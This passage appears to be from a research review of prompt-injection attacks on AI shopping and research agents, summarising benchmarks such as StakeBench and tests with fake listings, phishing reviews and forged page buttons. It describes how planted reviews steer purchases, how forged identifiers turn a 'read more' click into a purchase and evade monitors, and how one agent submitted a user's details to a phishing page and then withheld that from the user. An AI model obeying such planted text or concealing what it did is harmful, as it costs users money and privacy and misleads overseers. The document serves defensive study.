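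- The starting pool isn't a random sample. If an injection escaped both the classifier and the cues, it had no chance of entering the collection, so subtle attacks are probably underrepresented here as well.
- The judging models make mistakes. In the paper's own detection tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean pages. The vote should be stricter than one model alone, but if it passed just 1% of the harmless candidates, it would have put about 10,000 harmless pages among the 58,036.
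- Between the vote and the final review, the researchers dropped 45% of the production pages because of problems with privacy, realism or rendering. These losses have nothing to do with how common a type of attack is, and they may have affected some types more than others.
- When an injection failed to appear in all four formats, or a pair of pages failed another check at that stage, the researchers moved the text to a different place and tried again. Some of the 9,960 passages in user-generated blocks may have started elsewhere, and some that began in a review may have ended up in another part of the page.

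Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The collection contains 13,500 distinct production injections from the last quarter of 2025 and 4,281 from the first quarter of 2026. This is a fall of more than two thirds, in roughly the period when Google saw its malicious category grow. The fall may not reflect any change in attackers' behaviour, since the quarterly totals also depend on how many pages the classifier flagged and how many the researchers sampled.

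### Why neither study gives a rate per review

A developer would like to know what share of the reviews an agent reads contain injected text, but neither study measures this. Khodayari and colleagues have a clear denominator, the web pages a crawler visited, but most of those are not product pages. Chen and colleagues use pages that an agent actually read, but they started with pages that had already raised suspicion, so their collection can't be used to calculate a rate.

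The missing pieces are easier to see in a formula. Let r be the share of all pages an agent reads that contain an injection. Then

r = f·a + (1 − f)·b

where f is the share of pages that the detector flags, a is the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection, and b is the share of unflagged pages that contain one. BrowseSafe++ gives a rough value for a: the models confirmed 58,036 of 1,092,957 candidates, or 5.3%. It doesn't supply f or b. If the detector flagged 1% of pages, the flagged part alone would contribute about 530 injected pages per million. If it flagged 0.1%, the contribution would be 53. The second term could be larger than either figure, because nearly all pages are unflagged and even a very small b adds up.

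Even a reliable value of r would be a rate per page, and the number of reviews on a product page may range from none to hundreds. Attackers are also likely to concentrate on products with good margins and close competition, so an average over all products would understate the risk for some.

A developer can get a more relevant estimate from the agent's own records by drawing reviews at random from the saved contexts, including pages that no detector flagged, and having people read them. If they find no injection in n reviews, the upper limit of the true rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean reviews, the limit is one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that reads 40 reviews per task could still encounter an injection in up to 4% of tasks, if hostile reviews are spread evenly.

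This method would need about 375,000 clean reviews to show that the rate is below 8 per million. Reading a random sample can therefore rule out a common problem but not a rare one. For rare injections, the developer can also have people check everything the detector flags. This measures f and a directly, so the random sample is needed only to estimate b. Sampling each product category separately would help find the categories where attackers have concentrated.

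The estimate also needs to be repeated over time. Chen and colleagues grouped their production injections by attack type, position on the page and goal, and found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and another 133 by late September 2026. A detector tuned to the first 481 may miss the newer ones, and b would then rise while the number of flagged pages stayed the same.

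## Judging what an injected review can make a shopping agent do

An agent that reads an injected review may ignore it, obey it or fail at the whole task, and who is harmed depends on the outcome. Wang and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurs using StakeBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which a browser agent shops in a working online store. In the main tests, the attacker has already placed a review on a product page.

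### The test shop and the twelve harms

The store is OneStopMarket, part of WebArena, a collection of mock websites for testing agents. It keeps a record of orders, so the researchers could judge an attack by what the agent did as well as what it wrote. To repeat the tests with the code in *StakeBench*, the project's public repository, a tester registers a customer with an invented address, phone number and billing details, keeps that customer signed in, and plants the reviews for one attack at a time.

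In these tests, the user hands over the task and cannot step in afterwards. In the purchase tasks, the agent may pay with the saved details. An agent that had to stop for approval before paying would probably do less harm.

The attacker may also write the details that sellers supply, but every indirect attack in the main tests is in a review. So the results don't show how an agent would treat the same instruction in a seller's description.

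Wang and colleagues sort the possible damage into 12 harms, according to who suffers most directly.

| Who bears it | Harm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| User | Payment disclosure | Posts order or payment details in public |
| User | Personal disclosure | Posts a name, phone number or address in public |
| User | Induced purchase | Buys the product the attacker prefers |
| User | Order tampering | Changes the delivery address or the quantity |
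| Seller | Biased assessment | Judges or recommends a product as the attacker wishes |
| Seller | Rating manipulation | Posts a low rating or a hostile review |
| Seller | Malicious cancellation | Cancels or removes the item the user wanted |
| Seller | Order inflation | Places several orders where the user wanted one |
| Platform | Spoofed authority | Acts on a false notice that seems to come from the shop |
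| Platform | Unauthorised action | Takes a serious step only because a page called for it |
| Platform | Workflow bypass | Skips confirmations or other normal steps |
| Platform | Workflow loop | Moves from product to product without buying |

Only the last of the four platform harms has attacks of its own. Wang and colleagues attached the other three in advance, as extra labels, to attacks on users and sellers. Their description of platform harm as a "near-universal by-product" of the other attacks therefore follows from the labelling and is not a separate finding.

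The benchmark has 22 attack templates with blanks for details such as product names. Thirteen are indirect attacks, and nine are direct attacks included for reference. Filling each template for 12 product categories gives 264 cases. The researchers ran each case three times with each of four pairings of agent and model (NanoBrowser or BrowserUse with GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5-Flash), for a total of 3,168 runs, 1,872 of them indirect. Both agents kept their default settings, and the researchers tested no defences.

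Wang and colleagues selected the 13 indirect templates from a larger pool. They tried candidates on two other models and discarded many that were unrealistic, repetitive or hard to judge. StakeBench's success rates therefore apply to a selected set of attacks, not to the average hostile review. However, the researchers didn't revise the attacks after seeing how GPT-5 and Gemini responded, which a determined attacker might do.

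### When the attack succeeds and the task still completes

Each run receives separate yes-or-no labels. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. For nearly all the harms, the agent must act in the shop, so merely discussing the planted review doesn't count. The task deviation rate is the share of runs in which the user's own task failed or came out materially different. The behavioural irregularity rate is the share of runs with erratic behaviour, such as endless loops or false claims that a product has no reviews.

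The first two labels together give four outcomes. The table shows each one for a user who wants a certain kettle but will accept another if the reviews recommend one.

| Outcome | Attack succeeds? | Task disrupted? | With the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust behaviour | No | No | The agent buys the kettle the user named |
| Stealthy parasitism | Yes | No | The agent buys the attacker's kettle, and the order goes through normally |
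| Misaligned disruption | No | Yes | The planted review puts the agent off, and it buys nothing |
| Compounded failure | Yes | Yes | The review calls for three separate orders, and the agent places them |

Stealthy parasitism is the hardest of these to detect because the agent still completes the user's task. A user will look into it if no kettle arrives, or if three do, but has no reason to if one arrives at a fair price. A developer who monitors only whether tasks are completed will record a success.

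GPT-5 assigned the labels, although it was also one of the models under test. As a check, people independently labelled half of the runs, and they agreed with GPT-5 on 90.66% of the labels for attack success and 89.74% of those for task deviation. Wang and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5 erred more often towards success or failure, so a gap of a few points between two results may not reflect a real difference.

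### Results for each harm

Indirect attacks against NanoBrowser succeeded in 41.67% of runs with GPT-5 and 68.59% with Gemini. Against BrowserUse, they succeeded in 52.99% of runs with GPT-5 and 53.85% with Gemini. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, and a developer couldn't have predicted either change from tests of the model alone.

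The differences between harms are much larger than those between the overall rates. The next table averages the template results over the two agents, and its last column also averages over the two models.

| Harm | Success with GPT-5 | Success with Gemini-2.5-Flash | Task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disclosure | 1% | 32% | 38% |
| Personal disclosure | 0% | 36% | 44% |
| Induced purchase | 90% | 64% | 10% |
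| Order tampering | 27% | 84% | 4% |
| Biased assessment | 100% | 85% | 6% |
| Rating manipulation | 22% | 60% | 85% |
| Malicious cancellation | 83% | 76% | 19% |
| Order inflation | 17% | 42% | 46% |
| Workflow loop | 58% | 53% | 72% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents reliably resisted none of the harms. That is true of the four pairings taken together, but GPT-5 disclosed private details in only one of 144 runs. It was much better than Gemini at refusing things no shopper would ask for, such as posting an address in public, but worse when the review pushed it towards an ordinary purchase or cancellation. Gemini may have done better there partly because it left tasks unfinished, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the wrong product.

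Even GPT-5's low figures depend on the template. Two templates try to change where an order is delivered, and with GPT-5 one succeeded in 1 of 72 runs and the other in 38 of 72. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists other attacks that aim at the same harm.

Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, in about 58% of runs, compared with 50% for attacks on users. Most of that gap comes from one template, biased assessment, in which the agent only has to form a slanted opinion or recommendation. Without that template, the success rate for attacks on sellers drops to about 52%. Given the disagreement over labels, StakeBench doesn't establish that sellers are easier targets.

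Attacks on users disrupted the task least, in about 19% of runs, compared with 37% for attacks on sellers. Wang and colleagues report success and disruption rates separately and don't count the runs in each of the four outcomes, but the rates give a minimum for stealthy parasitism, where the attack succeeds without disrupting the task. If S is the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and D the share in which the task was disrupted, the share with stealthy parasitism is at least S − D. Calculating this minimum for every user-targeted template and pairing, with negative results counted as zero, gives an average of at least 40% of runs. Since these attacks succeeded in 50% of runs, at least four fifths of the successes left the task intact by the judge's standard.

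That standard is fairly generous. In the induced-purchase tests, the user had allowed the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one, so buying the attacker's product counted as completing the task. With one order-tampering template, BrowserUse with GPT-5 altered the delivery details in 32 of 36 runs, and the judge recorded no disrupted task in any of them. Few buyers would agree that the task was undisrupted, because the parcel would have gone to the wrong place.

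The standard also varies between templates. For one order-inflation attack, the judge's instructions count any extra order as a disruption. For the other, BrowserUse with GPT-5 placed extra orders in 24 of 36 runs, but the judge recorded only five disruptions. The contrast between users and sellers is therefore partly due to scoring. The finding that many successful attacks end in a normal-looking order is more reliable, because it depends only on whether the agent completed checkout.

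Some disruption would have occurred without any attack. The researchers reran 60 of the cases in an unmodified shop, and task deviation was 16 to 27 points lower, depending on the pairing. They don't report a matching figure for attack success, such as how often an agent cancels an order when no hostile review is present. The judge's instructions are based on the assumption that this would be very unlikely.

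### One purchase seen from three sides

In the kettle example, the user names a model and tells the agent to check its reviews and buy another kettle if they recommend one. An attacker has posted a review of the named kettle that directs AI agents to a different one at $39. The agent buys that second kettle with the saved card. In the closest StakeBench template, BrowserUse with GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in all 36 runs. With Gemini, each agent did so in 23 of 36 runs.

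The buyer sees an order for a kettle within the budget and perhaps a summary that cites the reviews. The kettle may be no worse than the one the agent would otherwise have bought, or it may fail after a month. Either way, the buyer would have to read the reviews to find out why the agent switched.

The seller of the first kettle loses the whole sale. To that seller, the agent's visit looks like any other visit that ended without a purchase. But the planted review is on the seller's own product page, so the seller can find it and has the strongest reason to report it.

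The shop still makes a sale, and its payment records look normal. It is harmed later if these sales move the attacker's kettle up the bestseller list, which would mislead people who shop without an agent. Only the shop can compare many orders, so it could notice that visits to one kettle's page keep ending in purchases of another.

StakeBench classifies this case as harm to the user, although the rival seller may well lose more. Anyone evaluating an agent for a marketplace should therefore look at the individual harms rather than the totals for users and sellers. The completed order that lets the agent's developer call the run a success is also the seller's evidence of harm.

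### What makes an attack more likely to work

Wang and colleagues varied one induced-purchase attack and found that it worked more often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. When the planted alternative was in the same product category, the attack worked in 70.83% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.17% with NanoBrowser. When it was in another category, the rates were 30.56% and 27.78%.

The likely reason is that the user's request covers the rival kettle. The user allowed the agent to choose a substitute based on the reviews, so it can obey the attacker without appearing to disobey the user. The request doesn't cover a garden hose, and an agent can reject one as a poor purchase without recognising an attack.

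This explanation fits the drop between the two categories, but attacks further from the user's goal didn't always succeed less often. In the third condition, where the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the success rate fell to 5.56% with BrowserUse but stayed at 27.78% with NanoBrowser, where the user's task was disrupted in nearly half of the runs.

The experiment also has no condition in which an honest customer recommends the other kettle. The agent might have bought it about as often in that case, since the user asked it to take the reviews into account. The rates of 71% and 79% therefore combine obedience to a planted instruction with ordinary trust in reviews, and a defence that removed only the instruction might not prevent all of these purchases.

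**Permission and urgency.** In a related test, the researchers removed parts of the user's request. The full request let the agent complete purchases with the account's saved details and described a rushed situation. The attack succeeded in 77.78% of runs with the full request, 65.97% without the permission, and 61.11% without the urgency. Wang and colleagues infer that the attacker partly exploits the freedom a user grants the agent.

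When they removed the permission, attack success fell by 12 points and task deviation rose by 11. When they removed the hurry, attack success fell by 17 points and task deviation rose by 19. Under the rules for induced purchases, an agent that buys nothing counts as both a failed attack and a disrupted task. Much of the fall in attack success could therefore come from agents that didn't finish shopping, so the results don't show that a narrower request makes an agent more careful.

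The attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started from the front page and 97.2% of runs that started at the injected text. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to runs in which the agent never reached the review. If they are right, and the agent obeys the review 97.2% of the time whenever it reaches it, then it would have reached the review in about 73% of the full runs (0.708 / 0.972) and missed it in about 27%.

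The full-task rate matches BrowserUse's result for products in the same category and probably comes from the same runs. The judge found a disrupted task in only 12.50% of those runs, so in at least another 17% the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. In some of these, the agent may have skipped the reviews, as the paper's explanation requires. In others, it may have read the planted review and disregarded it. If so, starting the agent at the injected text also made it more likely to obey, perhaps because it had read little else. The number of runs in which the agent reached the review would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

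The rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, as Wang and colleagues suggest, only if those agents are at least as likely to obey the review once they reach it. A developer can measure q and s separately by logging whether the planted review entered the context.

A star rating that contradicted the review made the attack, a malicious cancellation, less successful with GPT-5 but not with Gemini. The GPT-5 evidence seems to come from only one agent, NanoBrowser. With a matching rating, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 20 of 36 runs, the same as NanoBrowser's result for this attack, while BrowserUse's result was 31 of 36.

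Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as cross-checking, in which the model notices that the stars and the text disagree. But the hostile review was negative, so the rating that contradicted it was high, and GPT-5 may have counted that rating in the product's favour without noticing a conflict. Removing the rating would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

A rating could also have an unusually large influence in this shop. In an example shown in the paper, the planted review changed the rating on the product page from five stars to one. A single review couldn't do that to a product with dozens of honest ratings, so the agents may have had few other opinions to compare it with. A lone hostile review might be less persuasive on a busy marketplace.

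### Newer models on similar tests

The StakeBench repository has run logs only for GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which both date from 2025. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. It tested seven models in six configurations of open-source web agents, including two of BrowserUse. Its 158 injection tasks cover shopping, travel and social media, but the injected text is in places such as forms, links and hidden fields, not reviews.

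Injections succeeded in 37.59% of tasks with GPT-5.1, 36.48% with GPT-5.2 and 36.03% with Claude Opus 4.5. The much older GPT-4o had almost the same rate, 35.86%. But the newer models were far better at refusing harmful requests from users. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3.25% of these requests, compared with 32.15% for GPT-4o. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users evidently doesn't train it to resist instructions injected into a page.

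These rates leave out tasks that the agent could not perform. For every attack, Wu and colleagues built a harmless task that needs the same clicks, and they dropped the pair when an agent failed at both. StakeBench counts such runs as failed attacks, so dropping them would probably raise its rates.

The software around the model made a larger difference than the choice among newer models. Averaged over all seven models, injections succeeded in 8.04% of tasks with the agent Skyvern 1.0 and 49.44% with the agent SeeAct. For two commercial agents, the rates were 14.29% for Gemini Computer Use (with Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 16.67% for Claude Computer Use (with Claude Haiku 4.5).

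Wu and colleagues also ran the injection tasks with no injected text on the page, a comparison missing from StakeBench's figures for attack success. SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of tasks without injected text and 49.37% with it. In one such task, a form for choosing a course included a field for a card number, which an agent might fill in while completing the form. On such pages, the injection had little to do with the harm. For most of StakeBench's harms, the rate without injected text is presumably near zero, since an agent has no obvious reason to post an address on a kettle's product page, but that is an assumption.

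Tests further from shopping also show no simple trend. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model, and these rates were only weakly linked to the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a public competition, which included shopping bots, where an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these are shares of all attempts by human contestants and aren't comparable with StakeBench's.

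Newer models can also miss harmful changes during a purchase. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) covers tricks by the shop itself, such as changing the price during the purchase or adding an extra item to the basket. GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice the price changes. The older GPT-4o noticed and stopped in about 12% of those tasks under one of the two sets of instructions. The researchers say these tricks are hard to catch because the task still appears to be progressing.

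## Recognising reviews and listings that mislead without giving an order

Reviews and listings can cause harm without containing an instruction, just as a price that changes during checkout can make the user pay too much. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, notes that an agent can follow the user's plan step by step and still send money to the wrong account if an attacker supplied the account number. For a shopping agent, the values at risk include the price, the rating, the seller's identity and the button it is about to press.

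A defence that looks for commands misses such text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that to catch attacks that resemble ordinary persuasion, a filter would have to detect lies or misinformation, often without the context it needs.

Such a filter misses two of the things a hostile review can contain, false facts and forged parts of the page, and these need different defences.

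### A deal that is too good to be true

On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine models shop for Christmas presents 6,156 times, a test he describes in Search Engine Journal. Each of the six presents, which included a scented candle and an air fryer, had ten invented listings in the format Shopify uses to send products to shopping agents. The listings for a present were identical except for one feature each, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a full refund.

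One listing was an obvious fake. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews, and it cost a fifth to a quarter of what the others did. The fake candle was $6, while the rest were $24 to $40. The models could search the listings, ask the user a question, or buy. They bought the fake on 1,202 (37%) of the 3,240 shopping trips that included it.

| Model | Company | Bought the fake | Share |
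|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 0 of 360 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 57 of 360 | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 80 of 360 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 140 of 360 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 152 of 359 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 172 of 360 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 179 of 360 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | 206 of 360 | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic | 216 of 360 | 60% |

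A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), identifies two of the Claude models as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Each company's most capable model did best, but at both OpenAI and Google, the cheapest model bought the fake less often than the middle one. Anthropic had the best result and the two worst, so a developer can't assume that a good score for one model applies to the same company's cheaper models. Manić doesn't know why Opus never bought the fake, but guesses that something in its training makes it watch for such deals. The test used only one crude kind of fake, on six products, so Opus might have bought a more plausible one, such as a candle at $18 with a 4.9 rating.

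The user's wording strongly affected how often the models bought the fake. They bought it in 19% of trips when the request expressed no preference, 40% when the user asked for the very best product, and 53% when the user asked for the best value. If the listing's figures had been true, the $6 candle would have been the best value. The models mostly chose sensibly from the information they had, but they wrongly treated it as true.

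A listing's position also affected what the models bought. Manić varied the order so that each listing appeared first equally often. The models bought the fake in 65% of trips when it came first and in 34% when it came anywhere else. In more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 agents, MIT Media Lab researchers found that the agents' choices also depended heavily on order, as well as on rating, price and psychological nudges.

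A dishonest seller may also be able to influence the order in which products are listed. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Manić reports that Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher. When he gave three Claude models a list of coffees from that catalogue, two favoured the one with the most reviews. If a catalogue accepted a false review count, it could therefore move the listing up and also make a model more likely to favour the product.

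### Doubts that did not stop the purchase

In 315 shopping trips, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet, about to buy an air fryer, wrote that the low price could be a trap but that "nothing in the data points to that". This was fair, since the models had no tool for looking up a seller and could only check by asking the user. They asked ten questions, but all were about slipper size and none were about a suspicious deal.

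A developer could block any purchase in which the model expresses doubt. In this test, that rule would have prevented 137 of the 1,202 fake purchases, or 11%. Some of the models don't show their reasoning, so they may have had doubts that Manić couldn't count, but a developer couldn't act on those doubts either.

Each set of listings also included one with a note, hidden from human shoppers, that told AI systems to choose it. The models bought that listing in only 14 of the 6,156 trips, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made all 14 purchases. The same models accepted the false price and rating in more than a third of the relevant trips, a weakness that a test using only the hidden note would have missed.

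The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the fake deal had the lowest price and the highest rating, while the listing with the note had no advantage over the others. Manić also tried only one note. The planted reviews that Wang and colleagues selected worked far more often, although against older models. Manić's result is evidence that a crude command can fail where a tempting lie succeeds, but it can't establish that newer models resist commands in general.

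Manić called the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add their own checks. The shops were fictional and no money changed hands. The 37% therefore measures how often the models chose a bad listing from a short list, not how often real shoppers lose money.

iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes an older test in which Guardio, a security vendor, sent Perplexity's Comet browser to a fake Walmart online shop. Guardio says Comet bought an Apple Watch there in some runs but not in others. When iTnews tried shopping online with Comet, the browser filled the basket but refused to check out.

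An assistant may also recommend a dubious shop to a user. According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, the brand-protection company Podqi found risky sites in nearly 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers about shopping, and only 9% of those answers warned the user to stay away. Podqi's count of risky sites includes inactive domains as well as fraudulent ones.

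### A helpful tip about a discount

False information can also lead an agent to give away personal data. In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a test at F-Secure, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the answer. She built a mock marketplace and a shopping agent that ran on Claude Haiku. The agent's memory held an invented user's name, address, card details, date of birth and last four Social Security digits.

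The user asked the agent for the cheapest spring coat with good reviews and told it to do everything automatically. One review, supposedly from a customer, mentioned a 30% discount code and linked to an outside site where shoppers could get it. The site was a phishing page that asked for a name, date of birth and Social Security number.

In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened the site and submitted the details. In the other 88, it either ignored the tip or made up a discount code. When it had submitted the details, it almost never told the user, and usually reported only that it couldn't find or use the code.

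With 100 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. Kankaala also deliberately made the agent vulnerable, with an older, cheaper model and loose standing instructions. She predicts that companies will cut costs in the same way. No one else has reported repeating the test, but it does show that a review can extract private data from an agent by offering something the user wants.

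Kankaala reports that Haiku did not seem to follow textbook commands to ignore earlier instructions, though she doesn't say how many attempts she made. She says the discount tip worked because it fitted the task. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that an attack works better when its goal is close to the user's.

### A review that looks like a button

Forged page structure can mislead an agent without making it believe anything about the product. The forged button identifier mentioned earlier is an example, and it belongs to a class of attacks called *agent data injection*.

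*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* explains how this can turn a request to summarise reviews into a purchase. The agent's software converts the page into a numbered list of buttons, links and passages, and keeps a private record of which page element each number refers to. The model sees only the list. To press a button, it replies with a number, and the software clicks the matching element.

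The list also includes the text of each review. If part of a review resembles a list entry, the model may mistake it for another button. The attacker gives this fake button a harmless label, such as one for reading the rest of the review, and the number of the real purchase button. If the model replies with that number to read more, the software buys the product. The attack doesn't change the page's code or the software's private record.

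The paper expresses the difference from an ordinary injection in a short formula. Let I be the instructions from the user and developer, T the data that the agent's software produces, U the text that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's addition. If M is the model's output and ‖ means "joined to", then:

Injected command: M(I, T, U ‖ A) ≈ M(I ‖ A, T, U)

Agent data injection: M(I, T, U ‖ A) ≈ M(I, T ‖ A, U)

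In both attacks, the attacker can write only in the third-party text, U. The model mistakes an injected command for part of its instructions, and a forged button for part of the software's own data, T. Defences that separate instructions from data guard against the first mistake but not the second, because T and U are both data.

The researchers first tested six models without a live agent, on artificial pages in NanoBrowser's format. The forged button worked in 33.3% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 100% with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. On other structured data, such as emails and calendar entries, the rates ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% across the six models. All these rates are for an attacker who knows the agent's format, which is often possible to learn by running the agent or reading its code.

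They then attacked agents based on GPT-5.2 in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no extra defence, 49.1% of 108 agent data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 injected commands. The detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the commands but none of the data injections. Another monitor, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections. It flagged the other 14 but identified the forged data as the cause in only one, because the agent still appeared to be doing what the user had asked.

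None of those tasks involved shopping, so 49.1% isn't a rate for hostile reviews. The researchers also don't report how often the click attack worked on the three vulnerable agents, Claude in Chrome, NanoBrowser and Google's Antigravity. Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve each click, but the message didn't identify which element it would click. The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

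Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports; the report to OpenAI concerned its coding agent. NanoBrowser's developers had not replied when the paper came out in July 2026. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the method in a real attack.

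### Where injection ends and fake reviewing begins

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the text could also fool a person reading the page in a browser. The $6 candle and the discount tip could. A forged button couldn't, because the browser draws real buttons from the page's code, and a shopper would see the forgery only as an odd line of text inside a review.

In the notation above, an ordinary fake review leaves A in U, where it belongs. The model treats the review as a customer's opinion and gives it too much weight. The agent data injection paper makes the same distinction for another attack, in which applicants add invented experience to their résumés to influence an AI screening system. The paper doesn't count this as agent data injection because the system correctly treats the claims as the applicant's own words.

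Some cases are harder to classify. Kankaala calls her discount review an indirect prompt injection because it led the agent to visit a site and fill in a form. But the review was written as advice to shoppers, and a person might have followed the link too. OpenAI calls prompt injection a kind of social engineering, but its definition doesn't make clear whether friendly advice counts as an instruction. A review that imitates a notice from the shop is also hard to classify, because some shoppers would believe it even under a reviewer's name.

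The disagreement affects how people think about defences. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams and social engineering misleading. The comparison seems reasonable for false facts, which exploit a person's trust and a model's in much the same way. It fits forged page structure poorly, because that exploits how a particular piece of software presents a page to a model. Although no one can stop strangers from lying, the developer can change that software.

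### Checking facts and protecting the page's structure

To catch false facts, an agent needs to check a claim against a source that the claim's writer doesn't control. For the $6 candle, it could look up the seller, find the same product elsewhere, or check the rating on a site where the seller can't edit it. Judging a review by its style is unlikely to help. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake reviews written by language models from real ones.

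Letting the model decide when to check is risky. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* describes a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who tested eight models on choosing coffee. The models had to request each detail, such as the price or the package weight. With a vague goal, they chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit in 89% of sessions when requests were free and 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10. With a specific goal, the figures were 94% and 83%.

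The $10 charge is artificial, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. But extra checks also take real agents time and computing power, and many users make vague requests. It would be safer for the developer to require certain checks before a purchase.

Ordinary code can do some of these checks. A rule that stopped any purchase priced below half the median of similar products would have caught every fake in Manić's test, because each cost no more than about a quarter of the usual price. It would also stop some genuine clearance sales and miss fakes priced above the cutoff. Claims such as "leaked within a week" are harder to check, because often the only evidence is what other customers have written. Research agents have the same difficulty with claims they can't trace to an independent source.

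The simplest defence against forged structure is to use random identifiers when the agent handles the page. In the tests on artificial pages, they reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all six models when the attacker didn't know the identifier. When the attacker guessed it, the attack succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases, so the software should generate new identifiers each time it reads a page.

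Random tags on the names of data fields only reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% in the office, banking and travel tasks. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. In a shop, forged text might likewise look like several additional reviews, and the agent could count them all without needing any identifier.

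A developer can also have the software compare the model's stated purpose with the element the model is about to click. If the stated purpose is to open a review but the number belongs to a purchase button, the software can stop. The researchers didn't test this check, but the software's private record already contains the necessary information.

A stronger measure is to keep review text away from the model that chooses what to click. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces third-party text with labelled placeholders. When the agent needs something from a review, it sends a question to a second model that can read the text but can't act. The answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or one option from a fixed list. A forged button therefore can't reach the agent through an answer or through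 the list of elements it sees.

On ten mock websites, three models completed about as many tasks with this protection as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The guarantee depends on correctly labelling every part of the page that outsiders can write. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 labelling rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and they assume the site's owner is honest.

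Facts still need to be checked when masking is used. If the agent asks for the fake candle's rating, the second model can correctly report the 5.0 in the listing. That answer is in the permitted form, but the seller made up the rating.

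## Checking answers that research agents build from other people's pages

False statements like the made-up 5.0 rating are the main danger for a research agent, because it only produces answers. The user acts on those answers by buying the kettle, booking the hotel or taking the supplement. Even when an answer is wrong, the agent may not have taken any action that a developer could block, such as posting an address or placing an order.

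### From a question to a cited answer

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The agents differ in detail but share the steps in the table.

| Step | What the agent does | How one outsider's page can gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into several web searches | Different searches on one topic often return the same page |
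| Ranking | Receives an ordered list from a search engine | A forum thread can rank high on the site's reputation, whoever wrote the latest comment |
| Fetching | Opens the pages, or relies on their snippets | One added sentence can make up a third of a short snippet |
| Extraction | Cuts the text to a length limit, or picks the passages closest to the topic | A passage written for the topic may survive while honest ones drop out |
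| Synthesis | Merges the passages into a report | One person's opinion can become a general statement |
| Citation | Attaches links to the claims | The link makes the claim look checked |

An outsider may be able to mislead an agent that runs many searches without predicting its queries, because the searches often lead to the same places. Zhang and colleagues gave research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or finding a Mexican restaurant. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions about comparing products. These shares are probably higher than for questions in general, because the researchers chose topics on which people often seek advice from other users.

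They then simulated an attack by altering the search results on their way to the agent, without changing the live web. For each agent and topic, they took the user-written page that came back most often and added about 13 words to its snippet, promoting an invented business or product. The chance that the report names the invented product is

P(named) = P(returned) × P(named | returned)

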